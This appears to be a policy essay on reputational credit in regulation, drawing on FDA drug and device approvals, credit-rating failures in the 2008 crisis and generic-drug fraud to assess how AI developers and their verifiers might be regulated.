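A careful company can start cutting corners even if its managers make decisions the same way as before. Suppose the invented developer would have gained $100 million by cutting corners on any one of its early models. The expected loss of $200 million kept it careful. Then it builds a model for which the gain is $500 million, and the same calculation leads the same managers to cut corners. The company's clean record was genuine, but it covered only models for which cutting corners would have gained the company less than it expected to lose.

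Shapiro described firms that "milk" a reputation by lowering quality, collecting the old price until buyers notice, and then leaving the market. A firm has more reason to do this if it expects to lose its premium anyway, perhaps because it is running out of money or rivals are about to overtake it. Expecting to keep the premium for less time reduces its present value, as a higher discount rate does. At a discount rate of 30 percent instead of 10, the invented developer's original premium is worth only $133 million, and the expected loss from a lapse is $67 million. Economists have analysed credit-rating agencies in much the same way, since an agency can also sacrifice its reputation for short-term revenue.

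A reputation can also wear away when a firm expects to stay in business indefinitely. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player whose conduct others see only through noisy signals. The observers don't know whether the player is committed to certain conduct or simply follows her interests. Earlier work had shown that a patient, self-interested player can benefit from this uncertainty. Cripps and colleagues proved that the effect is temporary if she would not choose that conduct in a one-off encounter. In the long run, the observers almost certainly learn which kind of player she is.

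This happens because a single lapse barely changes a confident reviewer's belief. Suppose careful developers have a near miss in 10 percent of releases and careless ones in 20 percent. If a reviewer starts out 50 percent sure that a developer is careful, one near miss lowers that to 33 percent. If the reviewer starts out 99 percent sure, the same near miss lowers that only to 98 percent. A trusted developer can therefore lapse repeatedly with little loss of trust until enough evidence accumulates. Its incentive to avoid any single lapse is weakest when its reputation is strongest, which is also when reputational credit would reduce its checks the most.

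The theorem describes the very long run, and a dozen model releases are unlikely to make any reviewer 99 percent sure. But reviewers can become overconfident on much less evidence. The result also depends on reviewers missing some lapses. If they could see every lapse, the first one could end the developer's good reputation, and that threat could keep the developer careful indefinitely.

Cripps and colleagues note that reputations can also last if the player's type keeps changing, because observers never become certain. AI companies change their managers, owners and methods, so a reviewer has good reason never to be more than, say, 90 percent sure. In the example, a near miss would lower that confidence to 82 percent. A regulator could get a similar effect by giving recent conduct more weight and letting credit expire.

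### Harms larger than the company

Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, including the value of its reputation. Skipping a safety measure saves it $500 million but adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would cost other people $200 billion. The expected harm to others is $4 billion. Bankruptcy limits the company's own loss to $10 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million, which is less than it saves by skipping the measure. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

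Reputation cannot close the gap, because the company's $10 billion value already includes it. The company would have to be worth $25 billion before the risk to itself outweighed the saving. Closer inspection after a lapse can add to the penalty for smaller failures, but a company cannot lose more than it has. For catastrophic harms, regulators therefore have to rely mainly on checks before deployment.

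### Faster reviews for familiar firms

Reviewers can also give credit informally, and the best evidence comes from reviews of new drugs. Olson's *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (1997) studied reviews between 1990 and 1992. After accounting for differences between the drugs, she found shorter reviews for firms that were less diversified and did more research relative to their size. She concluded that reviewers treat such characteristics as signals of a firm's reputation or the quality of its application. She also found faster approval for firms with more employees and more applications. *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, likewise linked the speed and likelihood of approval to the applicant's experience and the priority the FDA gave the drug.

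Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, analysed 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including drugs the FDA never approved. After 15 months, the agency had approved over 40 percent of applications from the largest firms and 15 percent of those from small ones. Firms with about six more past submissions tended to get approval three months sooner. A firm with 30 submissions tended to get approval 15 to 18 months sooner than a firm with one, at a time when approved drugs took about 25 months on average. The agency's familiarity with the firms alone accounted for 30 to 55 percent of the large firms' advantage.

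Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed how this could happen even if firms had no political influence. In his model, a reviewer watches test results arrive and decides when to stop waiting. Approving a dangerous drug does lasting damage to the agency's reputation, so waiting for more evidence is valuable while the reviewer is uncertain. The reviewer approves once

estimated danger ≤ benefit of approval − value of waiting.

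A reviewer learns something about a firm's habits from each submission, and so starts the firm's next one with less uncertainty. The reviewer then gains less by waiting and approves sooner.

In the model, when two drugs have identical test results, one from a familiar firm with a somewhat worse safety record than average can win approval before one from an unknown firm. This happens because, up to a point, the reviewer's better knowledge of the familiar firm outweighs its poorer record. This kind of credit rewards a long record more than a good one, so it does little to encourage care.

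A second advantage goes to whoever enters a market first. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,080 new drugs that firms submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Later entrants for a disease took longer to approve, by 3.6 months for each standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order. This pattern depended much more on the disease than on the firm. Patients press harder for a first treatment than for later ones, so reviewers can take longer over a later drug, even a better one. Large firms benefit if they tend to enter first.

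### Learning or protection

Carpenter and colleagues found little support for the simplest rival explanation, that large firms use political influence. Foreign firms got approval about two months faster than American ones, older firms waited longer than younger ones, and lobbying had no consistent effect.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers were doing more than learning about firms' competence. *Arbiter of science*, a 2012 study of 839 approved applications, found that firms with high scientific status got approval faster. Status in fields unrelated to the drug had a stronger effect than status in the drug's own field, which should presumably matter more to a reviewer interested in competence. The blog post *FDA Serves Status* quotes a similar analysis in which firms in the top 15 percent for status spent about 200 fewer days in review than firms of median status.

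Learning probably explains a good part of the advantage, but these findings concern only speed. To find out whether familiar firms deserved the advantage, researchers would need to compare how safe the drugs turned out to be. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* gives a theoretical reason for caution. In their model, when testing is short, wrongly approved products come more often from large firms and wrongly rejected ones from small firms. The pattern reverses when testing is long. Testing a frontier model often takes only weeks, although "short" in the model does not correspond to any particular number of days.

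Whatever its cause, the delay hurts newcomers. Carpenter argues that waiting hurts small firms most, because they need the income from a first product and their investors want certainty. Medical devices show a related problem. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than the devices that followed, and that the difference had little to do with how novel the technology was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the share of firms short of money was 25 to 52 percent lower among these pioneers than among the followers.

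Regulators can speed up reviews without favouring familiar firms. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, estimated that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, about as much as a single firm gained from six past submissions. After 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers, the FDA sped up its reviews. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, found that reviewers also became less responsive to differences between firms. In Carpenter and colleagues' data, the estimated effect of past submissions fell by half, though the advantage of being a large firm barely changed.

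Regulators can also relax the rules for a whole type of product. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) found that when the FDA did this for some medical devices, the number and quality of new technologies rose, particularly among small and inexperienced firms. A regulator that eases checks only for companies with good records helps the firms that need it least.

### Newcomers in AI

A three-month delay is a small part of a drug's patent life, but it may be a large part of the time an AI model stays near the frontier. Among the rules of 2025 and 2026, California's law and the EU code are easier on smaller companies, but the code's exemption for similar models and the secrecy of the White House framework favour established developers. Faster assessment for developers with good records would add to that advantage.

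A regulator may also find a small industry convenient. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval systems like the FDA's may work partly because a limited number of firms make the products, which makes it easier to see who is developing and testing what. A smaller industry may therefore raise p in the reputation condition, but it would also have less competition. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) showed that a firm with a monopoly on one product can also use its reputation to capture the market for another, although consumers gain if several such firms compete.

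Shapiro's theory gives a reason to make newcomers wait for the premium. If they could earn it immediately, some would enter, cheat once and leave. This is less of a concern when entry requires a large investment that is hard to recover. Klein and Leffler showed that such investments also help to keep firms honest, since a firm that cheats can lose the value of what it invested. A failed AI developer can sell its chips, but it cannot recover the cost of training a model that nobody will use.

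A regulator could therefore offer the faster queue to any developer that passes the same tests and inspection, including a newcomer, and withdraw it after a serious lapse. A newcomer would then have that advantage to lose from its first release onward, before it had built up a record.

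## How financial rules came to rely on credit ratings, and what failed

Regulators who cannot examine every product themselves may rely on the reputation of someone who has. For most of the twentieth century, US financial regulators let a few private companies decide which bonds counted as safe, partly because those companies had judged bonds for so long. From 2007, the same companies had to withdraw thousands of their highest ratings on mortgage securities, a much newer product.

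### How ratings entered the rules

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch rate debts from AAA down to D, for default, and Moody's uses a similar scale starting at Aaa. Debts rated BBB or higher (Baa or higher at Moody's) are "investment grade", and anything lower is "junk". The borrower, or issuer, usually requests and pays for the rating, which the agency publishes free of charge. In 2008 these three companies accounted for 98 percent of outstanding ratings from agencies recognised by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Hunt noted in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009).

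In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, issued the first formal federal rule to use ratings. Banks could carry bonds rated BBB or higher at cost but had to write down lower-rated ones (Partnoy, 1999, *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*). In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed this test. Bankers objected that ratings described past performance and would give banks a false sense of security. The Comptroller answered that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments.

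Those early rules did not list the agencies whose ratings counted. The SEC changed that in 1975 with a rule on how much capital brokers must hold. The rule required brokers to discount the securities they owned by percentages that depended partly on ratings, and only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" counted. The economist Lawrence White told the US Senate in 2009 that this status had become a barrier to entering the rating business. At the end of 2000, only Moody's, S&P and Fitch had it.

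Bank capital rules show how much a high rating could be worth. Banks must fund part of their assets with capital, which is money that can absorb losses, such as shareholders' equity. A US bank needed at least $8 million of capital for an ordinary business loan of $100 million. From 2002, under a regulation called the Recourse Rule, it needed only $1.6 million for a securitised asset of the same size with one of the top two ratings. Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, points out that this made the highest-rated slices of complex securities more attractive to banks. Miller found that after the change, large banking groups active in securitisation held more of these slices relative to their assets, while smaller groups' holdings hardly changed.

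### Ratings as licences

The standard theory of rating agencies resembles Klein and Leffler's account of honest firms. An agency that misleads investors should lose their trust, and issuers should then stop paying for its ratings. Eight years before the mortgage crisis, Partnoy argued that regulation had undermined this incentive to be honest.

A rating agency that has no role in financial rules can sell only information. Once the rules refer to its ratings, it also sells what Frank Partnoy called a "regulatory licence", because a high rating lets banks and funds hold a bond, or hold it more cheaply. An issuer will pay for that even if investors learn nothing from the rating. A rival with better predictions cannot win that business unless the regulator recognises its ratings too.

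Partnoy illustrated the argument with an imaginary company that certifies meat. Shoppers trust it because its certificates have proved accurate. Then the government allows people to buy only certified meat and approves a handful of certifiers. The company can now certify meat bulked out with fat and filler without losing customers, as long as it keeps the government's approval.

He had some evidence that the licences were valuable. In 1991 the SEC barred money-market funds, which invest in short-term debt, from holding more than 5 percent of their assets in companies' second-tier debt, a category defined by ratings. He cites a 1992 study by the economists Crabbe and Post, which found that the gap between interest rates on medium-grade and high-grade debt then grew by more than half. A recession and several defaults probably explain part of the rise. The study also doesn't show whether the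 agencies became less accurate.

Partnoy concluded from the example of "structured investment vehicles" that ratings gave investors something other than accurate information. These companies borrowed money by selling AAA debt, bought other AAA debt that paid more interest, and kept the difference. If AAA had meant the same risk for both kinds of debt, investors could have bought the better-paying debt themselves.

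Cole and Cooley argued in *Rating Agencies* that reputation can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay for them. In their model, agencies rate honestly to protect their reputations. They were more critical of regulators' reliance on ratings. Partnoy largely agrees with them on this, but not on how much harm payment by issuers does on its own.

### An old name on a new product

In a mortgage securitisation, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into slices called tranches. The senior tranches lose money only after losses have wiped out the junior ones. This allowed banks to turn subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, into securities of which typically 80 to 95 percent were rated AAA.

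That rating depended on how many loans would fail together. In an invented pool of 100 equal loans, each loan has a 5 percent chance of a default that wipes it out, and the junior tranches absorb the first 20 defaults. If the loans default independently, the senior tranche loses money about once in 50 million such pools. If the average default rate is still 5 percent, but there is a one-in-twenty chance of a national fall in house prices that raises the rate to 30 percent, the senior tranche loses money about once in twenty pools. Years of data from a rising housing market would hardly distinguish the two cases.

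Collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, repeated the process. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described how CDOs created new demand for lower-rated mortgage tranches that had been hard to sell. Bankers pooled those tranches and cut the pool into new ones, many of which the agencies rated AAA. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that, in CDOs built from such securities, an average of about 70 percent of the underlying assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of other housing CDOs. About three-quarters of the CDOs consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006, so a single bad period could damage nearly everything in them.

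The agencies had rated corporate bonds since the early twentieth century. Banks had sold mortgage securities in tranches since the 1980s, but subprime ones became important only after 2000. Hunt argued that an agency cannot have a valuable reputation for rating something it has never rated, so it has little reputation to lose on a new product, even if it knows it cannot rate the product well.

Hunt accepted that bad mortgage ratings could also damage the agency's corporate-bond business, but thought that a large enough new market would outweigh the damage.

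The new market was large. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three big agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products.

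An issuer that disliked one agency's view of a deal could also take the deal to another, a practice known as ratings shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis* reports that CDO tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if some issuers had stopped at the first agency willing to give the rating they wanted.

### How many AAA ratings failed

According to the Commission's final report of January 2011, Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage-backed securities it had rated triple-A in 2006 by at least one step, and 73 percent to junk. Both figures cover one agency and one year, and both describe changes in the agency's opinion.

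Losses on AAA home-loan securities were far smaller than the downgrade figures suggest. By the end of 2013, those sold before the crisis without government backing had lost an average of about 2.3 percent, which was still a serious failure for debt that was supposed to be almost free of risk. CDOs did much worse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites the Maxim Group, which ran eight mortgage CDOs. Two of them missed interest payments even on bonds originally rated AAA, and the other six were downgraded to junk, including all their AAA bonds.

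The downgrades themselves also did damage, because so many rules and contracts referred to ratings. The Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), records that on one day in January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 residential mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Some investors then had to sell securities that had lost investment-grade status, which pushed prices down further. Because the rules relied on a few agencies, many institutions' safety depended on the same judgements, and all of them had to react when those judgements changed.

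### Whether reputable sellers sold better securities

The underwriters, the banks that assembled and sold these securities, also had reputations. They resemble AI developers more closely than the rating agencies do, because they made the product. In *Complex Securities and Underwriter Reputation*, Griffin, Lowery and Saretto (2014) tested whether underwriters with better reputations produced better securities. Their sample covered more than 14,000 deals issued from January 2000 to December 2010, backed by $10.1 trillion of loans and other assets.

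A larger share of the money invested in securities from the more reputable banks ended up in default. This held across mortgage securities, other asset-backed securities and CDOs. Griffin and colleagues explain this with a model in which buyers learn the quality of a simple security soon after purchase but may not learn the quality of a complex one until the next downturn. Until then, a bank with a good name can profit from its reputation by selling lower-quality securities, as Shapiro described.

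Bad luck could produce the same pattern if the best-known banks had happened to specialise in deals that the crisis hit hardest. *Do Banks Always Protect Their Reputation?* (2014), a summary of the research, answers this by reporting that high-reputation banks increased their sales after early 2007, when insiders could already see warning signs. This suggests that some banks were passing on risks they had recognised, although it does not show what any particular banker knew.

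He, Qian and Strahan (2012) compared the yields and later prices of similarly rated mortgage tranches from large and small issuers to test whether a given rating meant the same thing for every issuer. Among tranches sold between 2004 and 2006, those from large issuers had higher initial yields and later lost more of their value. He and colleagues concluded that investors had priced in a risk that the agencies were more generous to their biggest customers. If so, investors took account of who had issued a tranche, while the capital rules treated AAA tranches the same regardless of issuer. Alternatively, large issuers' loans may have been riskier in some way that the comparison missed.

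In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled when a rating agency's concern for its reputation keeps it honest. In their model, it does so only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When rating complex products becomes its main source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings, because investors most readily believe an inflated rating from an agency they trust.

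Mathis and colleagues also found that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA had risen over the eight years before their study. This fits the model but supports it only weakly, because the loans and the structure of the deals changed over the same period. The revenue figures from the Senate inquiry are stronger evidence, because they show the agencies moving towards the condition under which the model predicts failure.

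A much older mortgage boom, however, gives some evidence that a good reputation can indicate better lending. In the 1760s, Dutch banking partnerships sold securities backed by risky mortgages on plantations in the West Indies. *Going for Broke* (De Jong, Kooijmans and Koudijs, 2025) found that the partnerships with the best reputations had made better loans, and that their securities kept 17.5 percent more of their value when the market collapsed. The advantage was smaller where the managing partners had married into wealth or took a large share of profits early. Reputable partnerships also almost stopped issuing new securities near the end of the boom, according to an earlier version of the paper (2022), while American banks with strong reputations did the opposite in 2007.

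The difference may lie in who suffered when a firm lost its reputation. A Dutch partner could lose his own livelihood, whereas a New York banker might have collected several years of bonuses before the securities failed. A firm's reputation seems to be a better guide to its next product when the people making decisions will personally suffer if that product fails.

Size can also protect a firm from losing business after bad results. Gopalan, Nanda and Yerramilli (2011) studied banks that arrange large corporate loans and sell parts of them to other lenders. An arranger usually lost business after its borrowers went bankrupt, particularly if the bankruptcies suggested careless screening. But the dominant arrangers did not, and the effect was weak in years when many arrangers had borrowers go bankrupt.

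### The case for the agencies

The agencies had a respectable record on ordinary companies. A 1958 study by W. Braddock Hickman, cited by Partnoy, found that 10 percent of corporate debt rated Aaa by Moody's defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40 percent of debt rated Ba. The agencies have mainly presented ratings as a ranking of risks, without a fixed default rate for each letter, and lower-rated corporate debt did default more often.

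Partnoy thought this record made the agencies look better than they were, since they often downgraded a company only after its troubles had become public. A rating corrected just before a default looks accurate in the statistics but gives investors little warning. The ranking defence is also weaker for mortgage securities. Hunt points out that the agencies described their ratings as consistent between traditional and new products, so investors had reason to think an AAA mortgage tranche was about as safe as an AAA company.

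A second defence is that banks, investors and regulators also failed to expect a national fall in house prices, so even an honest agency would have rated many securities too highly. This probably explains much of the overall failure, but it does not explain why securities from large issuers did worse than equally rated ones from small issuers, since all of them faced the same fall.

The agencies also had warnings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate inquiry had released internal documents showing that staff at Moody's and S&P discussed the worsening mortgage market, but the firms failed to act on it. Some of the error came from false information. UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) reports that Griffin reviewed more than 80 papers and the legal settlements of 11 banks and concluded that researchers had underestimated the role of fraud. An agency deceived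 about the loans is less to blame than one that ignored what it knew, but in both cases the rating's accuracy depended on the information the seller supplied.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress accepted much of Partnoy's argument in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations for reliance on credit ratings. Each agency then had to remove references to the ratings and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate.

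For securitised assets, bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula that calculates the capital a bank needs from the quality of the loans in the pool, the share of them in arrears, and the loss that the junior tranches can absorb. The formula uses evidence about each security, but it can still go wrong if arrears are low only because house prices are rising. Since 2015, money-market funds have had to determine for themselves that an investment carries minimal credit risk. The SEC did not remove ratings from Regulation M, which governs trading during securities offerings, until 2023.

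Section 939A did not apply to state insurance regulators or private contracts, and many of these regulators and contracts still refer to ratings. It also did not change who pays for ratings, and Insurance Journal noted in 2011 that the Act had done little about payment by issuers. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each complex deal, but the final Act sent that idea to the SEC for study, and the SEC never adopted it. Mathis and colleagues had proposed a similar "platform" that would stand between issuers and agencies and handle the payments. The three big agencies still produced 95 percent of US ratings in 2020, by the SEC's count.

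Studies of the reforms have found little improvement in accuracy. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, which had also exposed agencies to heavier legal penalties. After the Act, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations. This suggests that pressure on a checker can make it more cautious without making it better at telling good products from bad.

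Replacing ratings can also weaken a rule. In 2009, state insurance regulators began basing capital requirements for mortgage securities on estimates of each security's expected losses instead of its ratings. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found that the new system left insurers with almost no required buffer against losses worse than expected. Insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets.

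### Lessons for AI models

A developer known for safe chatbots may ask for reputational credit on an agent that runs for days with access to a company's systems. Its record on chatbots is then like the rating agencies' record on corporate bonds, which was real but came from a different product. Investors could easily miss that difference because both kinds of debt carried the same AAA label. A single label such as "low risk" for all AI models could similarly hide differences in what a reviewer knows about each one.

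Having companies pay their own assessors may be a worse problem in AI than it was in finance. Some proposals would let developers choose and pay their own independent verifiers, the outside bodies that check a model or company against a standard. Rating agencies had thousands of corporate customers, but their incentive to rate accurately still weakened as complex products came to dominate their income. A verifier whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would depend on each for a fifth of its revenue. A regulator could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning the verifier and fixing its fee in advance.

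The comparison is weaker on other points. Nobody can check a bond rating until the borrower pays or defaults, but a second laboratory with access to an AI model can repeat many of the first laboratory's tests within weeks. This makes careless verification easier to expose, at least for the abilities that tests can measure. An underwriter could also sell its worst securities and be rid of them, whereas a developer that offers its model over the internet continues to run it and has more reason to care how it behaves. A developer that publishes its model's weights is closer to the underwriter's position.

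AI regulators also lack an alternative that financial regulators had. Partnoy wanted rules to replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond. Investors lose their own money if they misjudge that risk. No market sets a comparable price on the danger from an AI model, and most of the people it could harm never bought anything from its developer.

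## Shorter reviews for products that resemble approved ones

Regulators of medicines and medical devices often rely on a product's likeness to an earlier one, whereas financial regulators relied on the name of whoever had judged a bond. In an abbreviated approval, a maker shows that its new product closely resembles one already on the market, and so skips some of the tests that a wholly new product would need. This differs from reputational credit because eligibility depends on how similar the product is to the earlier one, however well known the company is.

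The reviewer then has to judge whether two similar products will be equally safe. For most pills, reviewers can judge this well from the chemistry. Such judgments have been much less reliable for medical devices. The EU's code for AI models now includes a shorter form of review too.

### Copying a medicine

Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug in the United States generally had to supply its own evidence that the drug was safe and worked, even though the original's maker had already done so. The Hatch-Waxman Act of that year created the abbreviated new drug application, which lets the maker of a generic drug rely on the original's animal studies and clinical trials. The maker must still show the FDA that its product has the same active ingredient in the same strength and form, that its factory can make the product to a consistent quality, and that the product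 delivers the drug into the blood as the original does.

Testing that last point usually takes a few dozen healthy volunteers. Each takes the generic on one occasion and the original on another, and researchers track the drug in their blood for hours or days. They compare the peak concentration and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration over time. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, with a 90 percent confidence interval around it. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. (The limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 80 percent is 1/1.25.)

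The entire interval has to fit within the limits, so the rule is stricter than allowing a generic to deliver 20 percent less of the drug, which is how people often read it. In a hypothetical study of 24 volunteers whose blood levels typically vary by 20 percent between doses of the same product, a generic averaging 88 percent of the original's level would have an interval of 79.8 to 97.1 percent. It would fail because the lower end is below 80 percent. Small or noisy studies produce wider intervals, so poor evidence makes it harder for the applicant to pass. Davit and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 2,070 studies comparing generics with originals in 2009 and found that total exposure to the drug differed by about 3.6 percent on average.

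The inference is sound because a swallowed drug has nearly all its effects after it enters the blood. The original's trials established what the molecule does to patients at the blood concentrations the original produces. Another maker's tablet that produces the same concentrations of the same molecule on the same schedule will have nearly the same effects. The inactive ingredients can still differ, and one occasionally causes an allergic reaction.

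The FDA requires more evidence when blood levels are a weaker guide to a drug's effect, as with an asthma inhaler, which acts in the lungs before much of the drug reaches the blood. The limits are tighter for the blood thinner warfarin because a small error in dose can be dangerous. Biological medicines are large molecules grown in living cells, and nobody can copy them exactly, so Congress created a separate and more demanding route for the copies in 2010. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping one costly requirement for many of these copies, a trial comparing their efficacy with the original's, because laboratory analysis had become better than the trial at finding differences.

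Every generic also has to match the original, even when other generics are already on sale. If each were compared with the previous generic and delivered 10 percent less, the fifth would deliver 59 percent of the original's dose.

### The generic drug scandal

In late 1987 some generic drug companies noticed that the FDA was approving their rivals' applications faster than theirs. The agency would not investigate without proof, so one company hired a private investigator, who searched his target's rubbish. FDA employees had taken cash, cars and gifts in return for giving some companies preferential treatment in the review queue. The FDA's contact for the congressional inquiry that followed describes these events in Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014).

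James Ritz, who investigated the industry for the FDA, said in an oral history recorded by the agency (2001) that the first generic to win approval took most of the generic market, and later ones could only chip away at it. A few weeks' lead could therefore be worth far more than a bribe. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that a former chief executive of American Therapeutics was sentenced to two years in prison for paying four officials more than $60,000. Frank Young, who ran the FDA, partly blamed the generic companies, saying that many had put "tremendous pressure" on reviewers after the 1984 reforms, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs* (1989).

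Fraud in the applications themselves matters more for judging the short route. The generic company Bolar had trouble copying Dyazide, a blood-pressure drug, so it put the contents of brand-name capsules into its own shells and sent those for testing. The laboratory was therefore comparing the brand with itself. Another company, Vitarine, did much the same. In 1991 Bolar agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $10 million in fines (Los Angeles Times, *Pharmaceutical Firm to Pay Huge Fines*, 1991).

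Years earlier, in 1982, a testing laboratory called Pharmakinetics had written to Bolar questioning whether the tablets it had received were Bolar's own. Bolar then sent tablets that looked legitimate, testing went ahead and the FDA approved the drug. The agency found the letter only during its later fraud investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*.

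Other companies kept two sets of manufacturing instructions, one for the factory and one for the FDA. Ritz described tablets that passed their blood test and then crumbled when the company tried to make them in bulk. Staff ground them up, added more binder and pressed them again, without repeating the test that the change required.

Young sent inspectors to the thirty largest generic manufacturers. Ritz recalled that they found problems at every one, though he could not say that every company had committed fraud. By Lachman Consultants' count, courts convicted 22 companies and 70 people, and companies lost or gave up hundreds of approvals. Lachman Consultants also reports no apparent threat to public health, but the harm from a slightly weak pill is rarely obvious, and Ritz was less sure about the heart drugs.

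Equal blood levels still implied equal effects, but the blood levels in the files came from a different product. A short application makes this kind of fraud easier because so much depends on one small study. Bolar only had to switch some capsules, whereas a company faking a full application would have to corrupt years of results from many hospitals.

As one remedy for that trick, the FDA has required laboratories since the early 1990s to keep reserve samples of the products they test, so that inspectors can check later what was in the capsules. In the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, Congress cited evidence of "significant corruption" in abbreviated approvals and told the government to bar any company with a relevant federal felony conviction from submitting such applications for one to ten years. A second offence within ten years makes the ban permanent. To end a ban early, a company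 normally has to show that it has corrected the causes and that audits found its other applications free of fraud. A company can therefore lose access to abbreviated approval because of a bad record, but a good record does not shorten the process further.

Fraud returned anyway, for example in factories of the Indian company Ranbaxy. Using an outside laboratory doesn't guarantee reliable data either. The FDA concluded that violations at a Houston laboratory owned by Cetero were so pervasive that its studies from April 2005 to August 2009 might be worthless. The agency had approved about 100 drugs, 81 of them generics, partly on the basis of the laboratory's tests, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

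### Devices and their predicates

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the main US law on drugs and devices. The maker picks a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA accepts this if the two devices have the same intended use and the same technology. If the technology differs, the new device must still have the same intended use, perform as well as the predicate, and raise no new kind of safety question. Few of these applications include clinical trials.

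A hip implant has no active ingredient, and no single measurement describes everything it does in the body. Two implants can have the same purpose, similar materials and similar bench-test results, but still wear differently after five years of walking. The reviewer has to decide which differences matter, often before there is enough evidence to know.

The choice of predicate is another weakness. When Congress began regulating devices before sale in 1976, it let new ones claim equivalence to those already in use, most of which nobody had formally assessed. A newly cleared device can then serve as a predicate for the next. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one such chain back.

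They started with the ASR XL, a hip replacement from DePuy in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. Congress had always intended such high-risk devices to go through full premarket approval, which requires clinical data, but it let them use the 510(k) route until the FDA wrote the necessary rules. In December 2012 the FDA still had not written them for 19 types of device. The FDA cleared the ASR XL through the 510(k) route in July 2008 without a clinical study.

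The ASR hip implant's chain of predicates went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 52 versions of the cup and 15 of the ball or its sleeve. Makers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so each part of a new combination might be matched to a different device. Some devices used as predicates had gone out of use because they performed badly. The ASR cup was shallower than most, which made the ball more likely to press on the rim and shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue.

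In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients with the device needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled it worldwide. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how the implants performed in patients (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements until 2016.

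Ardaugh and colleagues write that clearance means only that the FDA considers a device no less safe and effective than its predicate. If nobody has assessed the predicate, the device is being compared with one whose safety and effectiveness are unknown. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had similarly found in July 2011 that the 510(k) route could not, as designed, establish that devices were safe and effective. It advised the FDA to replace the route instead of modifying it further, but also said it had found no public health crisis from unsafe devices.

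Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had used the 510(k) route and had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same class. Compared with matched controls, devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves.

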